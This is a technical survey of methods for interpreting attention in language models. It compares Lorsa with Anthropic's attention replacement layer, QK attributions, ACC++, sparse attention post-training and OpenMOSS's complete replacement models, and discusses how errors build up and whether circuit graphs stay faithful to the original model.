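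Lorsa also decomposes one layer at a time. If a model splits one computation between layers 5 and 7, Lorsa will find two heads that look unrelated or redundant, and neither will account for the full effect. He and colleagues suggest a version that covers several layers, as cross-layer transcoders do for MLPs. That could shorten circuits, but it would be harder to design for attention, because each layer's attention pattern depends on a residual stream that earlier layers have changed.

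## How have others tried to explain attention?

Lorsa replaces the heads of an attention layer with new ones. Most other researchers have kept the original heads and tried to explain what they write, how they work together or why they attend where they do. Anthropic tried to build a substitute layer very similar to Lorsa but never got it to train well. A more radical option is to retrain the model to make its attention simpler.

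### Dictionaries for attention outputs

The simplest method is to train a sparse autoencoder on an attention layer's output, as the Fudan team did in 2024. Kissane and colleagues studied this method in more depth and used it for their survey of GPT-2 Small's heads. They trained the autoencoder on the concatenated outputs of a layer's heads, taken before the layer's last matrix mixes them. Each feature's direction then has one slice per head, and the length of a slice shows how much that head contributes to the feature. If three slices have lengths of 6, 3 and 1, the heads' shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

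In GPT-2 Small, these autoencoders had between 3 and 21 active features per token, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with the reconstruction kept between 76% and 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions. The researchers judged about 80% of the features interpretable. They also used the features to investigate why a model has several induction heads that seem to do the same job. They found that some of these heads need a long stretch of repeated text before they copy the next word, while others need only a short one.

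Kissane and colleagues traced features back through earlier attention layers with the attention weights fixed, but their tool could not trace features through MLP layers. Ge and colleagues had solved that problem a month earlier with transcoders.

Attention-output autoencoders were less useful for circuit tracing than one might expect. Jermyn and colleagues added them to Anthropic's attribution graphs, where they showed the layer and position of each attention step. But the new features often resembled ones already in the graph, or were easy to guess from it. Different heads can also produce the same feature on different prompts, and the features do not explain why those heads attended where they did. Each Lorsa head, by contrast, has a single attention pattern, though that pattern still needs explaining.

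### Anthropic's Attention Replacement Layer

Anthropic's closest parallel to Lorsa is the Attention Replacement Layer. It also has many more heads than the original layer, receives the same input and learns to reproduce the same output. The main difference is in how the two designs keep their heads simple. Lorsa gives every head one value dimension and limits how many heads are active. Jermyn and colleagues let each head have any width and added a penalty for complexity:

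$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\;\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is the head's combined matrix for attending, and $W_{OV}$ is its combined matrix for moving information. The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it tends to grow with the number of directions the matrix uses.

The exponent determines which jobs the penalty splits among several heads. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.75 and every direction has a singular value of 1. One head might do four unrelated skip-trigrams, simple associations in which an earlier word and the current word together make some third word more likely. Both norms are 4, so the penalty is $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$. Four separate heads would have a penalty of 1 each, or 4 in total. An induction head that matches words along four directions and copies along four also has a penalty of 8.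 Splitting its copying among four heads would raise the total to about 11.3, because each head would need the full matching circuit and have a penalty of $(4 \times 1)^{0.75} \approx 2.8$.

| Job | Penalty with one head | Total penalty with four heads |
|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated skip-trigrams | 8 | 4 |
| Induction along four directions | 8 | 11.3 |

The penalty therefore separates unrelated jobs but keeps induction together, whereas Lorsa also splits induction. Anthropic's design seems better in principle, since the team later found no single natural width for attention units.

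Jermyn and colleagues found replacement heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, and called these results signs of life. But they had trouble scaling the layer to many heads, had many settings to tune and lacked a clear measure for comparing versions. They concluded that the approach could probably work, but not easily. Lorsa avoids some of these difficulties because it has no complexity penalty to tune, and its shared QK circuits make thousands of heads practical.

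He and colleagues describe Lorsa as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to extract sparse and interpretable attention computation. Anthropic had evidently tried earlier, since its note on the Transformer Circuits Thread is dated 28 April 2025, one day before the Lorsa paper. The Fudan team could hardly have known Anthropic's results, but it could have known about the idea, because He and colleagues cite a January 2024 update in which Anthropic proposed a wide, sparse attention block. Lorsa still seems to be the first substitute of this kind that anyone trained successfully and published.

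### Mixtures of the original heads

After these difficulties, Jermyn and colleagues tried multitoken transcoders, which reuse the original attention patterns. An encoder first turns the residual stream at every position into sparse features. Each feature $k$ then has a weight $m_h^k$ for every head $h$ in the layer, and uses them to mix the heads' patterns into one:

$$z_i^k=\sum_{j\le i}\Big(\sum_h m_h^k A_{ij}^h\Big) f_j^k$$

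Here $f_j^k$ is the feature's strength at the earlier position $j$, and $z_i^k$ is the strength that arrives at position $i$, where a decoder writes it to the output. The layer can also give a feature some weight on its own position, so that the layer can imitate an MLP.

In the earlier "Potter" and "wizard" example, a feature could give head A a weight of 1 and head B a weight of −1. The mixture then attends to "Potter" with a weight of 0.4 and ignores "wizard". Lorsa would need to learn a new QK circuit to do the same.

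Multitoken transcoders can also produce negative attention, which a softmax cannot. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. They suggest that such features may detect changes between tokens, as an edge detector finds boundaries in an image. Another feature attended to tokens that broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s.

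Anthropic's evidence for attention superposition was that these mixtures did better than single heads. Some of that advantage may arise because a mixture is more flexible and can fit small details unrelated to real attention units. But features restricted to one head were also less interpretable, which is harder to explain by flexibility alone.

Jermyn and colleagues tested whether the choice of what to move goes together with the choice of where to attend. They trained an ordinary autoencoder together with a decoder that moved each of the autoencoder's features through a single head. The features were harder to interpret than those of a multitoken transcoder, and the error was comparable or worse unless very few features were active. This favours methods like Lorsa, which learn both choices together.

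Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, point out that the features a head moves are not necessarily those that determine its attention score. The Lorsa head for "you" is an example, because it moves "you" but finds the right position partly through features for the previous word.

The second experiment is less favourable to Lorsa, because it suggests that decomposing each layer separately, as Lorsa does, will describe some mechanisms twice. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error, so the layers probably represent much of the same information. The team chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so the overlap may be smaller elsewhere.

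### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns as given. Kamath and colleagues addressed this gap in Anthropic's attribution graphs in July 2025 with QK attributions, which divide an attention score among pairs of features in the same way as the Fudan team's QK rule. They write each stream as a sum of features, a bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$, then multiply out:

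$$\Big(\sum_k c_k d_k+b+\varepsilon_i\Big)^{\top} W_Q^{\top}W_K\Big(\sum_l c'_l d_l+b+\varepsilon_j\Big)$$

Because the errors remain in the formula, researchers can see how much of the score the features fail to explain.

A large model has too many heads to inspect them all, so Kamath and colleagues also calculate head loadings, which measure how much of an edge each head carries. For a source feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $j$, and a target with strength $a_t$ and direction $v_t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

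$$a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{\top}W_O^hW_V^h\,v_s\right)A_{ij}^h$$

The researchers pick the heads with the largest loadings and apply QK attributions to those. Each edge spans only one layer, so they do not have to consider chains of heads.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier works used their strategy for attention scores, in less depth. They say the most closely related work computed QK attributions for indirect object identification and analysed them alongside transcoder graphs, which fits what Ge and colleagues did in May 2024. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues group the Fudan and Anthropic papers as work that decomposes attention with autoencoder features. Keith Wynroe and Lee Sharkey took a related approach in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), using a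 sparse mask to limit which pairs of features may interact.

Anthropic's main advance was to test such explanations in a large model, Haiku. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at the "Sally" position, but only from the input to those heads' keys. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

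Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect a hydra effect, in which later heads attend to "Sally" instead.

In the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the important heads attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active there. A constant term on the query side made the heads favour correct answers in general, and this preference was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, and report that the results supported this explanation. They could not determine how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs from other tokens.

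Another example shows what an attribution graph can miss when it holds attention fixed. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and other heads that do so when they conflict. They had expected to find features that computed the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as "18+5=23".

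QK attributions still explain the original heads one at a time, which is the difficulty that Lorsa is meant to remove.

### How many dimensions does attention need?

One-dimensional queries and keys did not work well in Lorsa, and Jermyn and colleagues had a similar problem with QK diagonalization. They passed a head's queries and keys through separate encoders and let each query feature interact only with the key feature with the same index. With 1,000 features on each side, an attention score has 1,000 possible terms instead of a million.

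With one-dimensional features, the researchers struggled to reduce the normalised error of the attention patterns to about 0.25 without activating too many features. However many features they trained, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They suspected that one dimension was too few and began testing features with more dimensions.

One of Kamath and colleagues' examples shows why. Haiku completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" after an earlier "Aunt Mary Sue". Some heads match "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, and separately match "name of an aunt or uncle" on both sides. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. A one-dimensional head could not keep the two matches apart. If the two query features had strengths of $p$ and $q$ along its single direction, and the two key features $r$ and $s$,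 the score would be

$$(p+q)(r+s)=pr+qs+ps+qr$$

The last two terms are the unwanted ones. With two dimensions, the head can put each match in its own dimension and avoid them.

Lee and colleagues measured the number of dimensions directly in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct. They paired each query with keys that matched it on some property and keys that did not, keeping everything else as similar as possible. For each group, they averaged the products of query and key entries into a matrix, then subtracted one matrix from the other. They estimated the property's dimension as the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the difference, measured by its squared entries.

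Categories such as fruits and animals needed one dimension each. In prompts like "the jam is in box Z", a model can find the right box by its place in the list or by the word "jam". Finding it by place usually needed two or three dimensions, and finding it by word usually needed nine or ten. Swapping these components between two boxes moved most of the attention to the wrong box. Researchers must choose a property in advance, so the technique cannot discover attention units on its own, which Lorsa is meant to do.

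These results support the Fudan team's decision to give queries and keys many dimensions. They also suggest that a head with a single job might need far fewer dimensions than the 128 in Llama's original heads. Lorsa may need all 128 because each of its QK circuits does many jobs.

### Signals in the original weights

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) explain attention with ACC++, a method that doesn't require training a dictionary or a substitute layer. ACC++ splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of query and key directions using singular value decomposition. It then works backwards from a head that attends to a particular token.

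1. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of the embedding and all earlier heads and MLP layers.
2. It projects each output onto each of the QK directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each signal affects the attention weight, then removes the strongest ones in turn until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. It repeats the process for the earlier heads that wrote the removed signals.

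ACC++ measures the weight after the softmax, so it accounts for competition between positions, which the QK rule does not. In the "Harry Potter" example, the two positions had scores of 3.8 and 2.4. A signal that added 2 to both scores would look important in a list of contributions to the score of 3.8. But it would not change either attention weight, so ACC++ would attribute nothing to it.

The circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. A language model wrote descriptions of the signals, and a test checked whether each description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

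ACC++ also provides independent support for one of the Fudan team's results. Ge and colleagues had argued from two prompts that GPT-2 Small uses different strategies depending on which name comes first. Franco and colleagues traced many prompts, in 15 wordings, and GPT-2's circuits fell cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names. When the correct name came second, the circuit relied on a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", much like the Fudan feature for a name after "and". When it came first, the signals were more general cues about sentence structure. The two groups also shared many signals, just as the two Fudan circuits shared some features. Pythia-160M's circuits did not divide this way and depended more on the wording.

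The method can find that an MLP layer wrote a signal but not why, which is a large gap. Its directions are also perpendicular to one another, and a head with 64 query dimensions has at most 64 of them, so the method may fail to separate features in superposition. Lorsa doesn't explain MLP layers either. Transcoders can fill that gap, but a researcher first has to train both and accept their errors.

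### Training a model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the model instead of the method of explanation. They add a gate to every connection between two tokens in a head. The gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it opens depends on the query and key. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss close to a target:

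$$\min_\theta \sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}\,|G_\ell| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{loss}\le\tau$$

Here $G_\ell$ is the set of open gates in layer $\ell$, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\tau$ is the target loss.

GPT-2 and OLMo-7B evidently did not need most of the attention connections they had been using. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its connections, fewer than ten per head in a 64-token passage, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to 3.50. The larger OLMo-7B ended up using 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5%.

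The circuits also became much smaller. To explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer when copying a sequence of letters, the researchers needed 61 heads in the original model but 9 in the sparse one. They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions. In the sparse version, accounting for 90% of an edge in the attribution graph took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer connections between tokens. Finding which heads carried a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours.

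On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of these heads depended on features for "opposite" and "large", which agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku for a similar French prompt.

Even with sparse connections, a head could still do different things on different prompts. Lorsa addresses that problem more directly. More importantly, the small circuits are in the retrained model, and the original may solve the same tasks differently. Researchers who want to understand the original still have to explain its dense attention.

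## Can transcoders and Lorsa together give a complete and faithful circuit?

To explain a trained model, OpenMOSS's complete replacement models (CRMs) replace its MLPs with sparse transcoders and its attention layers with sparse Lorsa modules. The active units of both become nodes in one graph. "Complete" means that every MLP and attention layer has a substitute. The substitutes may still reproduce their layers' outputs poorly, or reach the right output through a different computation from the model's.

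A faithful circuit can also omit parts that matter. Chen and colleagues note that when an OR gate joins two identical paths, favoring small circuits encourages dropping one of them. Removing components in combination could reveal both paths, but 1,000 candidates already make 499,500 pairs. Adding Lorsa doesn't help attribution find such backup paths.

### From a two-layer trial to Qwen3-1.7B

He and colleagues first combined transcoders and Lorsa in an appendix to the April 2025 Lorsa paper, using a transformer with only two layers. They traced contributions backwards through transcoder features and Lorsa heads. To explain where a Lorsa head attended, they looked for the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention score, as Ge and colleagues had done for ordinary heads. This gave them a clear graph of induction.

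Induction depends on an earlier head marking what a later head attends to, so the trial showed that a graph can connect Lorsa heads in different layers through their queries and keys. The team had failed to do this in larger models. The trial hardly tested the transcoders, because He and colleagues found no interesting graphs that involved transcoder features. They attributed this to the limited abilities of such a small model. They also gave no figures for how accurately the transcoders and Lorsa together reproduced the model.

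OpenMOSS introduced CRMs in February 2026 in *Bridging the Attention Gap*. By April, its replacement layers for Qwen3-1.7B were on Neuronpedia as Llama Scope 2. The label "8x" in Neuronpedia's *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64* means that each layer has eight Lorsa heads per residual stream dimension, or 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 heads, of which 64 are active at each token. The sample settings in OpenMOSS's documentation use four times as many heads and four times as many active heads per token.

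With 64 Lorsa heads active per layer, each token has 1,792 active heads across the model's 28 layers. A ten-token prompt has 17,920, not counting transcoder features, so these graphs need heavy pruning too. The release's file names suggest a separate transcoder for each layer, although He and colleagues had proposed pairing Lorsa with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

### How to read a CRM graph

Lin and colleagues illustrated the launch with a prompt Anthropic had used for Haiku, about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Information about Dallas has to travel from that word to the last position, where the model predicts "Austin". Anthropic's graph doesn't show the attention heads that carry it. In a CRM graph, the information has to pass through Lorsa nodes. Neuronpedia draws these as triangles and transcoder features as circles.

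The edges follow the rules for the separate substitutes. Take an upstream node $s$, either a transcoder feature or a Lorsa head, that writes direction $d_s$ with strength $c_s$. Its contribution to a later transcoder feature with encoder row $e$, at the same position, is

$$c_s\left(e^{\top} d_s\right)$$

and its contribution to a later Lorsa head $h$ at position $i$, from position $j$, is

$$A^h_{ij}\,c_s\left(w_v^h\cdot d_s\right)$$

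Every edge therefore crosses at most one attention pattern, which belongs to the head at the end of the edge. Information that crosses five attention layers must appear at five Lorsa nodes or in the errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature of strength 2 is active at "Dallas", and that a Lorsa head at the last position attends to "Dallas" with a weight of 0.6. If the head's value vector matches the feature with a factor of 1, the feature contributes 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2 to the head. If the head's output direction matches a "say Austin" feature with a factor of 0.5, the head contributes 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 to that feature. Anthropic's graph would include that 0.6 in a single edge from "Texas" to "say Austin". The CRM graph has two edges, with the head as a node between them, so a researcher can inspect what else the head responds to.

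Head 16198 in layer 27, the last layer, is an example of what such a node contains. Neuronpedia labels it "say 'replace'". The token it raises most is the Chinese word for "replace", followed by "replacement", "replace" and, a little further down, "substitution", with scores from about 53 to 60. The tokens it lowers most have nothing obvious in common and score only about −15. So the head writes one meaning in at least two languages. The label covers only this output. A researcher would look at the head's z pattern to learn where it gets its information, and at the results of QK tracing to learn why it attends there.

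### QK tracing

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the top "pairwise" and "marginal" contributors to each Lorsa node's attention. A pairwise contributor is a query-side feature paired with a key-side feature. A marginal contributor is presumably a single feature, measured by its combined effect across everything on the other side.

In the earlier "Harry Potter" example, the current "Harry" and "first name" features were paired with the "previous token was Harry" and "surname" features at "Potter". The four pairs contributed 3.0, 0, 0.3 and 0.5 to the score. On the key side, "previous token was Harry" therefore has a marginal contribution of 3.0 + 0.3 = 3.3, and "surname" has 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The marginal list is much shorter than the pairwise one, because twenty earlier layers have 1,280 active Lorsa heads in total at each position, and those alone form 1.6 million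 pairs.

Two details of Qwen3-1.7B complicate the arithmetic. The model normalises its queries and keys, and it then rotates them by an angle that depends on position, which is how it keeps track of word order. OpenMOSS's sample settings give Lorsa the same two steps. Up to a constant factor and the terms for errors and biases, the score is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\rho_i\,\rho'_j}\sum_k\sum_l c_k\,c'_l\left(d_k^{\top}W_Q^{\top}R_{j-i}W_K\,d_l\right)$$

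where $\rho_i$ and $\rho'_j$ are the normalisation scales of the query and the key, and $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. The scales depend on all the features at once, so a researcher has to hold them fixed, as with LayerNorm. Even then, the factor for a pair of features changes with distance. A "first name" feature might match "surname" strongly one token away and hardly at all ten tokens away. QK weights in this model are therefore less general than the fixed weights between two transcoder features.

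He and colleagues worried that heads sharing a QK circuit might not be separately understandable. How many heads share each one depends on the number of QK circuits, which Neuronpedia doesn't list for this release. OpenMOSS's documentation suggests multiplying the 16 original heads by the expansion factor, which would give 128 QK circuits with 128 Lorsa heads each. At the permitted minimum of 16 circuits, 1,024 heads would share each one. But only 64 heads are active at a token, an average of one for every two circuits if there are 128 circuits, or four per circuit if there are 16. On a single prompt, a traced attention pattern may therefore be used by very few active heads, even if it was trained for use by hundreds.

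Like the team's earlier QK rule, QK tracing explains scores but not the competition between positions in the softmax.

### Error build-up

Kamath and colleagues, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, had rejected a very similar setup because errors built up from layer to layer. They used residual-stream dictionaries instead.

A CRM keeps the arrangement they rejected, and Lorsa's errors are larger than those of the attention-output dictionaries they had in mind. A CRM also has more sources of error than a graph that uses only transcoders. The original heads are linear once the attention weights are fixed, so a transcoder-only graph traces contributions back through them exactly, whereas a CRM uses Lorsa to approximate this step.

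Suppose errors supply 20% of the influence at every MLP step and 10% at every attention step. After three steps of each, a transcoder-only graph can trace 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence. The CRM gives a more detailed account of attention but can trace only (0.8 × 0.9)³, or 37%.

Errors build up faster when they point the same way. The residual stream in Qwen3-1.7B collects outputs from 56 attention and MLP layers. An error of length 0.3 from each would add up to a length of about 2.2 if the errors pointed in unrelated directions, or 16.8 if they all pointed the same way. The errors probably align somewhat, because a feature that one layer's dictionary is too small to include may also be missing from the next layer's.

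The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can make errors seem smaller than they are, because variance is proportional to the square of length. An error with 20% of the variance is about half as long as the reconstruction, which has the other 80%. A later unit that reads both equally well will typically get half as much input from the error as from the reconstruction.

Error nodes make the graph exact for its own prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt because the error terms are specific to it. If a researcher changes "Dallas" to "Oakland", the model needs new error terms, which the first graph does not predict.

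Neuronpedia's pages for the release explain how to read the graphs but give no reconstruction errors, graph scores or interventions for Qwen3-1.7B. Transcoder graphs of other models give some idea of what a good score is. The usual measures are the replacement score and the completeness score. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from the input tokens. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

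| Substitute | Model | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, Anthropic | 18-layer research model, one prompt | 0.61 | not given here |
| Per-layer transcoders, Anthropic | The same prompt | 0.37 | not given here |
| CLT, subgraphs for two "capitals" circuits | Gemma-2-2B | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The last row comes from *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, and the others from *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement and completeness scores can differ widely because errors compound only in the replacement score. In a chain of four steps where every node gets 80% of its input from features, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is 0.41. A CRM could therefore have a high completeness score even if most of the influence on its answer came from errors. The low score for per-layer transcoders is also a concern for the Qwen3-1.7B release, which seems to use them.

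Even the replacement score can make a model look better than it is. Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs on the same 100 prompts, and the JumpReLU version came second on replacement despite having the worst reconstruction. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths. This is possible because the score sums absolute values. Suppose the features together contribute 1.0 to a logit and the errors contribute 0.5. If one feature supplies the 1.0, its share is 67%, but if two features supply 3 and −2, their share is 91% with the same error. A CRM has Lorsa heads as well as transcoder features, so a fair comparison with a transcoder-only model would have to allow for the extra nodes.

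*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for a stricter standard. It classes both FVU and the replacement score as measures of reconstruction, and uses "replacement" only for how well the whole substitute model matches the original when it runs by itself. It measures this match by how often the two models agree on the top token and how far apart their predicted probabilities are. Testing a CRM this way would mean running all 28 Lorsa layers and all 28 transcoders with no error terms.

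The most direct way to answer Kamath and colleagues would be to compare three graphs on the same set of prompts: transcoders with the original attention, transcoders with Lorsa, and residual-stream dictionaries. Nothing in the CRM's design suggests that it avoids their objection. It may still be worth using on prompts where the errors happen to be small, because it keeps the linear edges through MLPs that residual-stream dictionaries lose.

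### Right output, wrong route

A substitute with no error could still compute its output differently from the layer it replaces. Zhuo and colleagues cite an argument that CLTs are "incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits". The incentive arises because one CLT feature can write to several layers. Suppose a model detects A in layer 1, uses it to produce B, and then uses B in layer 2 to produce C. A faithful substitute needs two active features, one that turns A into B and another that turns B into C. A CLT can produce the same output with one feature, which reads A in layer 1 and writes B there and C in layer 2. The error is the same and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training favours the single feature, even though it skips the step from B to C.

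The difference matters for interventions, because suppressing B removes C in the original model but not in the substitute, where C depends directly on A. The training data limit the shortcut somewhat, since B may also occur without A, but the CLT can learn another shortcut for each common cause of B.

Anthropic presents the ability to skip steps as an advantage because it removes repetition from the graph. But the graph doesn't show whether a shortcut removes a repetition or a real step. A CRM with separate transcoders for each layer avoids this particular problem, since a feature that reads in layer 1 can't write to the MLP output of layer 2. However, its paths are longer and its error is probably higher.

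Lorsa creates a similar problem for attention. A transcoder-only graph takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it correctly shows which positions the heads attended to. Lorsa learns its own patterns and has to match only the layer's output. Suppose an earlier layer has copied the topic of a sentence from the word "president" to the comma after it, and the original heads read the topic from the comma. A Lorsa head could read it from "president" and produce almost the same output. Its z pattern would look more sensible than the original heads' pattern, and QK tracing would correctly explain an attention pattern that the model never used.

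Starting training from the original query and key weights, as OpenMOSS advises, should make this less likely, though training can still change the patterns. An experimenter could check a suspicious case by changing the activation at the comma in the original model. If the output changes but the z pattern shows no contribution from the comma, the Lorsa head has the wrong source.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a replacement model that encourages simple circuits by limiting both the number of active features and the average number of connections per feature. Many of the features and connections made sense, but the dictionaries sometimes failed to find the direction that mattered to the computation. The author also took the attention patterns from the original model and called this a deficiency of the approach. Lorsa is meant to fill this gap, although using the original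 patterns is also safer.

Anthropic's researchers also have doubts about transcoders. In a Transformer Circuits Thread note, they propose replacing MLP layers with mixtures of linear transforms (MOLTs), which they found more faithful than transcoders to the original layer's mechanism. An active transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, whereas a MOLT unit applies a linear map, so the direction it writes depends on its input. One unit can therefore do work that a transcoder would split among many features. OpenMOSS's software can already train MOLTs, so a future CRM could use them.

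The graphs are still useful. Lindsey and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses for intervention experiments, and a CRM can suggest hypotheses about attention that a transcoder graph can't. For instance, if QK tracing indicates that a head attends to "Potter" through a "previous token was Harry" feature, an experimenter can remove that feature from the keys of the original heads and see whether they stop attending to "Potter". Anthropic's "Aunt Sally" experiment was a test of this kind. A wrong hypothesis does little harm if someone tests it, but it does much more if people read the graph as a description of the model.

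### Would neurons do as well?

Neuron circuits can be as sparse and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features, given two changes of method. Yet the case for sparse dictionaries rests partly on early comparisons, such as the one by Marks and colleagues, in which feature circuits were much smaller than neuron circuits.

One change is to use the values before the MLP layer's second matrix as the neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them individually. Earlier comparisons used the entries of the layer's output vector. The second matrix mixes the neurons together to produce those entries, so there is little reason for any one entry to have a separate role. The other change replaces integrated gradients, a noisy way of estimating each component's effect, with the RelP rules, which hold the gates and attention weights fixed, much as the Fudan team did in 2024.

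*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* goes a step further and claims in its subtitle that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". It builds a replacement model out of the neurons themselves. For each token it keeps only the top $k$ neurons, which gives a pruned output $y$, and then adds a small learned correction:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b$$

Here $W_{\text{recon}}$ starts as the identity matrix, so training begins from the plain pruned output. $W_{\text{skip}}$ passes on part of the layer's input $x$ directly. The simplest version has no correction, and the most elaborate adds a term for each neuron, with separate vectors for positive and negative activations.

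If such a model works about as well as a transcoder, the neurons are the better choice for questions of faithfulness. They exist in the original model, so researchers can switch them off there without first translating a dictionary feature into a change of activation. The transcoder's main advantage would then be interpretability. A circuit of 100 neurons is sparse, but it explains little if each responds to several unrelated things. It is unclear whether transcoders have this advantage, since the CLT features in Goodfire's replication were not obviously easier to interpret than the original neurons.

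This objection applies only to the transcoders in a CRM. Attention has no counterpart to MLP neurons, because the individual value dimensions of a head are arbitrary. Anyone who wants units smaller than a head has to learn them or choose a rule for finding them. A replacement model that kept the original MLP neurons and used Lorsa for attention would have fewer learned parts than a CRM and might have less error. Comparing the two would also show how much the transcoders contribute.

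### Models that need no substitute

Researchers can avoid substitutes by training a model that is easier to interpret. OpenAI has done this with a weight-sparse transformer, which is trained so that most weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers can follow them directly, without a dictionary or error nodes.

Lin and colleagues worked with OpenAI to put one of these models on Neuronpedia. The model was trained only on Python code, and both positive and negative activations of its neurons carry meaning. For example, one neuron's most positive activations are on the keyword "for", and its most negative are on the function "sorted". In a related project, Weightpedia, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim try to explain individual weights. They set one weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples of code, and look at samples with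 changes ranging from small to large. They aim to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters, which is a much stricter test than asking whether a feature's top examples look alike.

The Neuronpedia release covers only the MLP layers of the weight-sparse model, and Lin and colleagues advise caution because nobody has fully validated it yet. The larger limitation is that people don't use this model in practice. A weight-sparse model can show what a clean circuit for a task looks like, but an ordinary model may do the same task in another way. A CRM describes an ordinary model, though less exactly.

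*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies a milder version of the same idea by retraining only the attention. Researchers can then identify the few original heads behind an edge without a Lorsa layer, but they still need transcoders for the MLPs.

Sparse weight decomposition, by contrast, leaves the trained model alone and splits its weight matrices into simple parts:

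$$W=\sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

Each part reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$, like a Lorsa head without the attention. Training looks for parts such that any given input needs only a few of them. Because the parts add up to the original weights, using all of them leaves no error, and any mechanism a researcher finds has a basis in the model's own parameters. A circuit that keeps only the important parts does have some error, since the omitted parts may each have a small effect. In an attention layer, decomposing the query and key matrices also doesn't explain the softmax.
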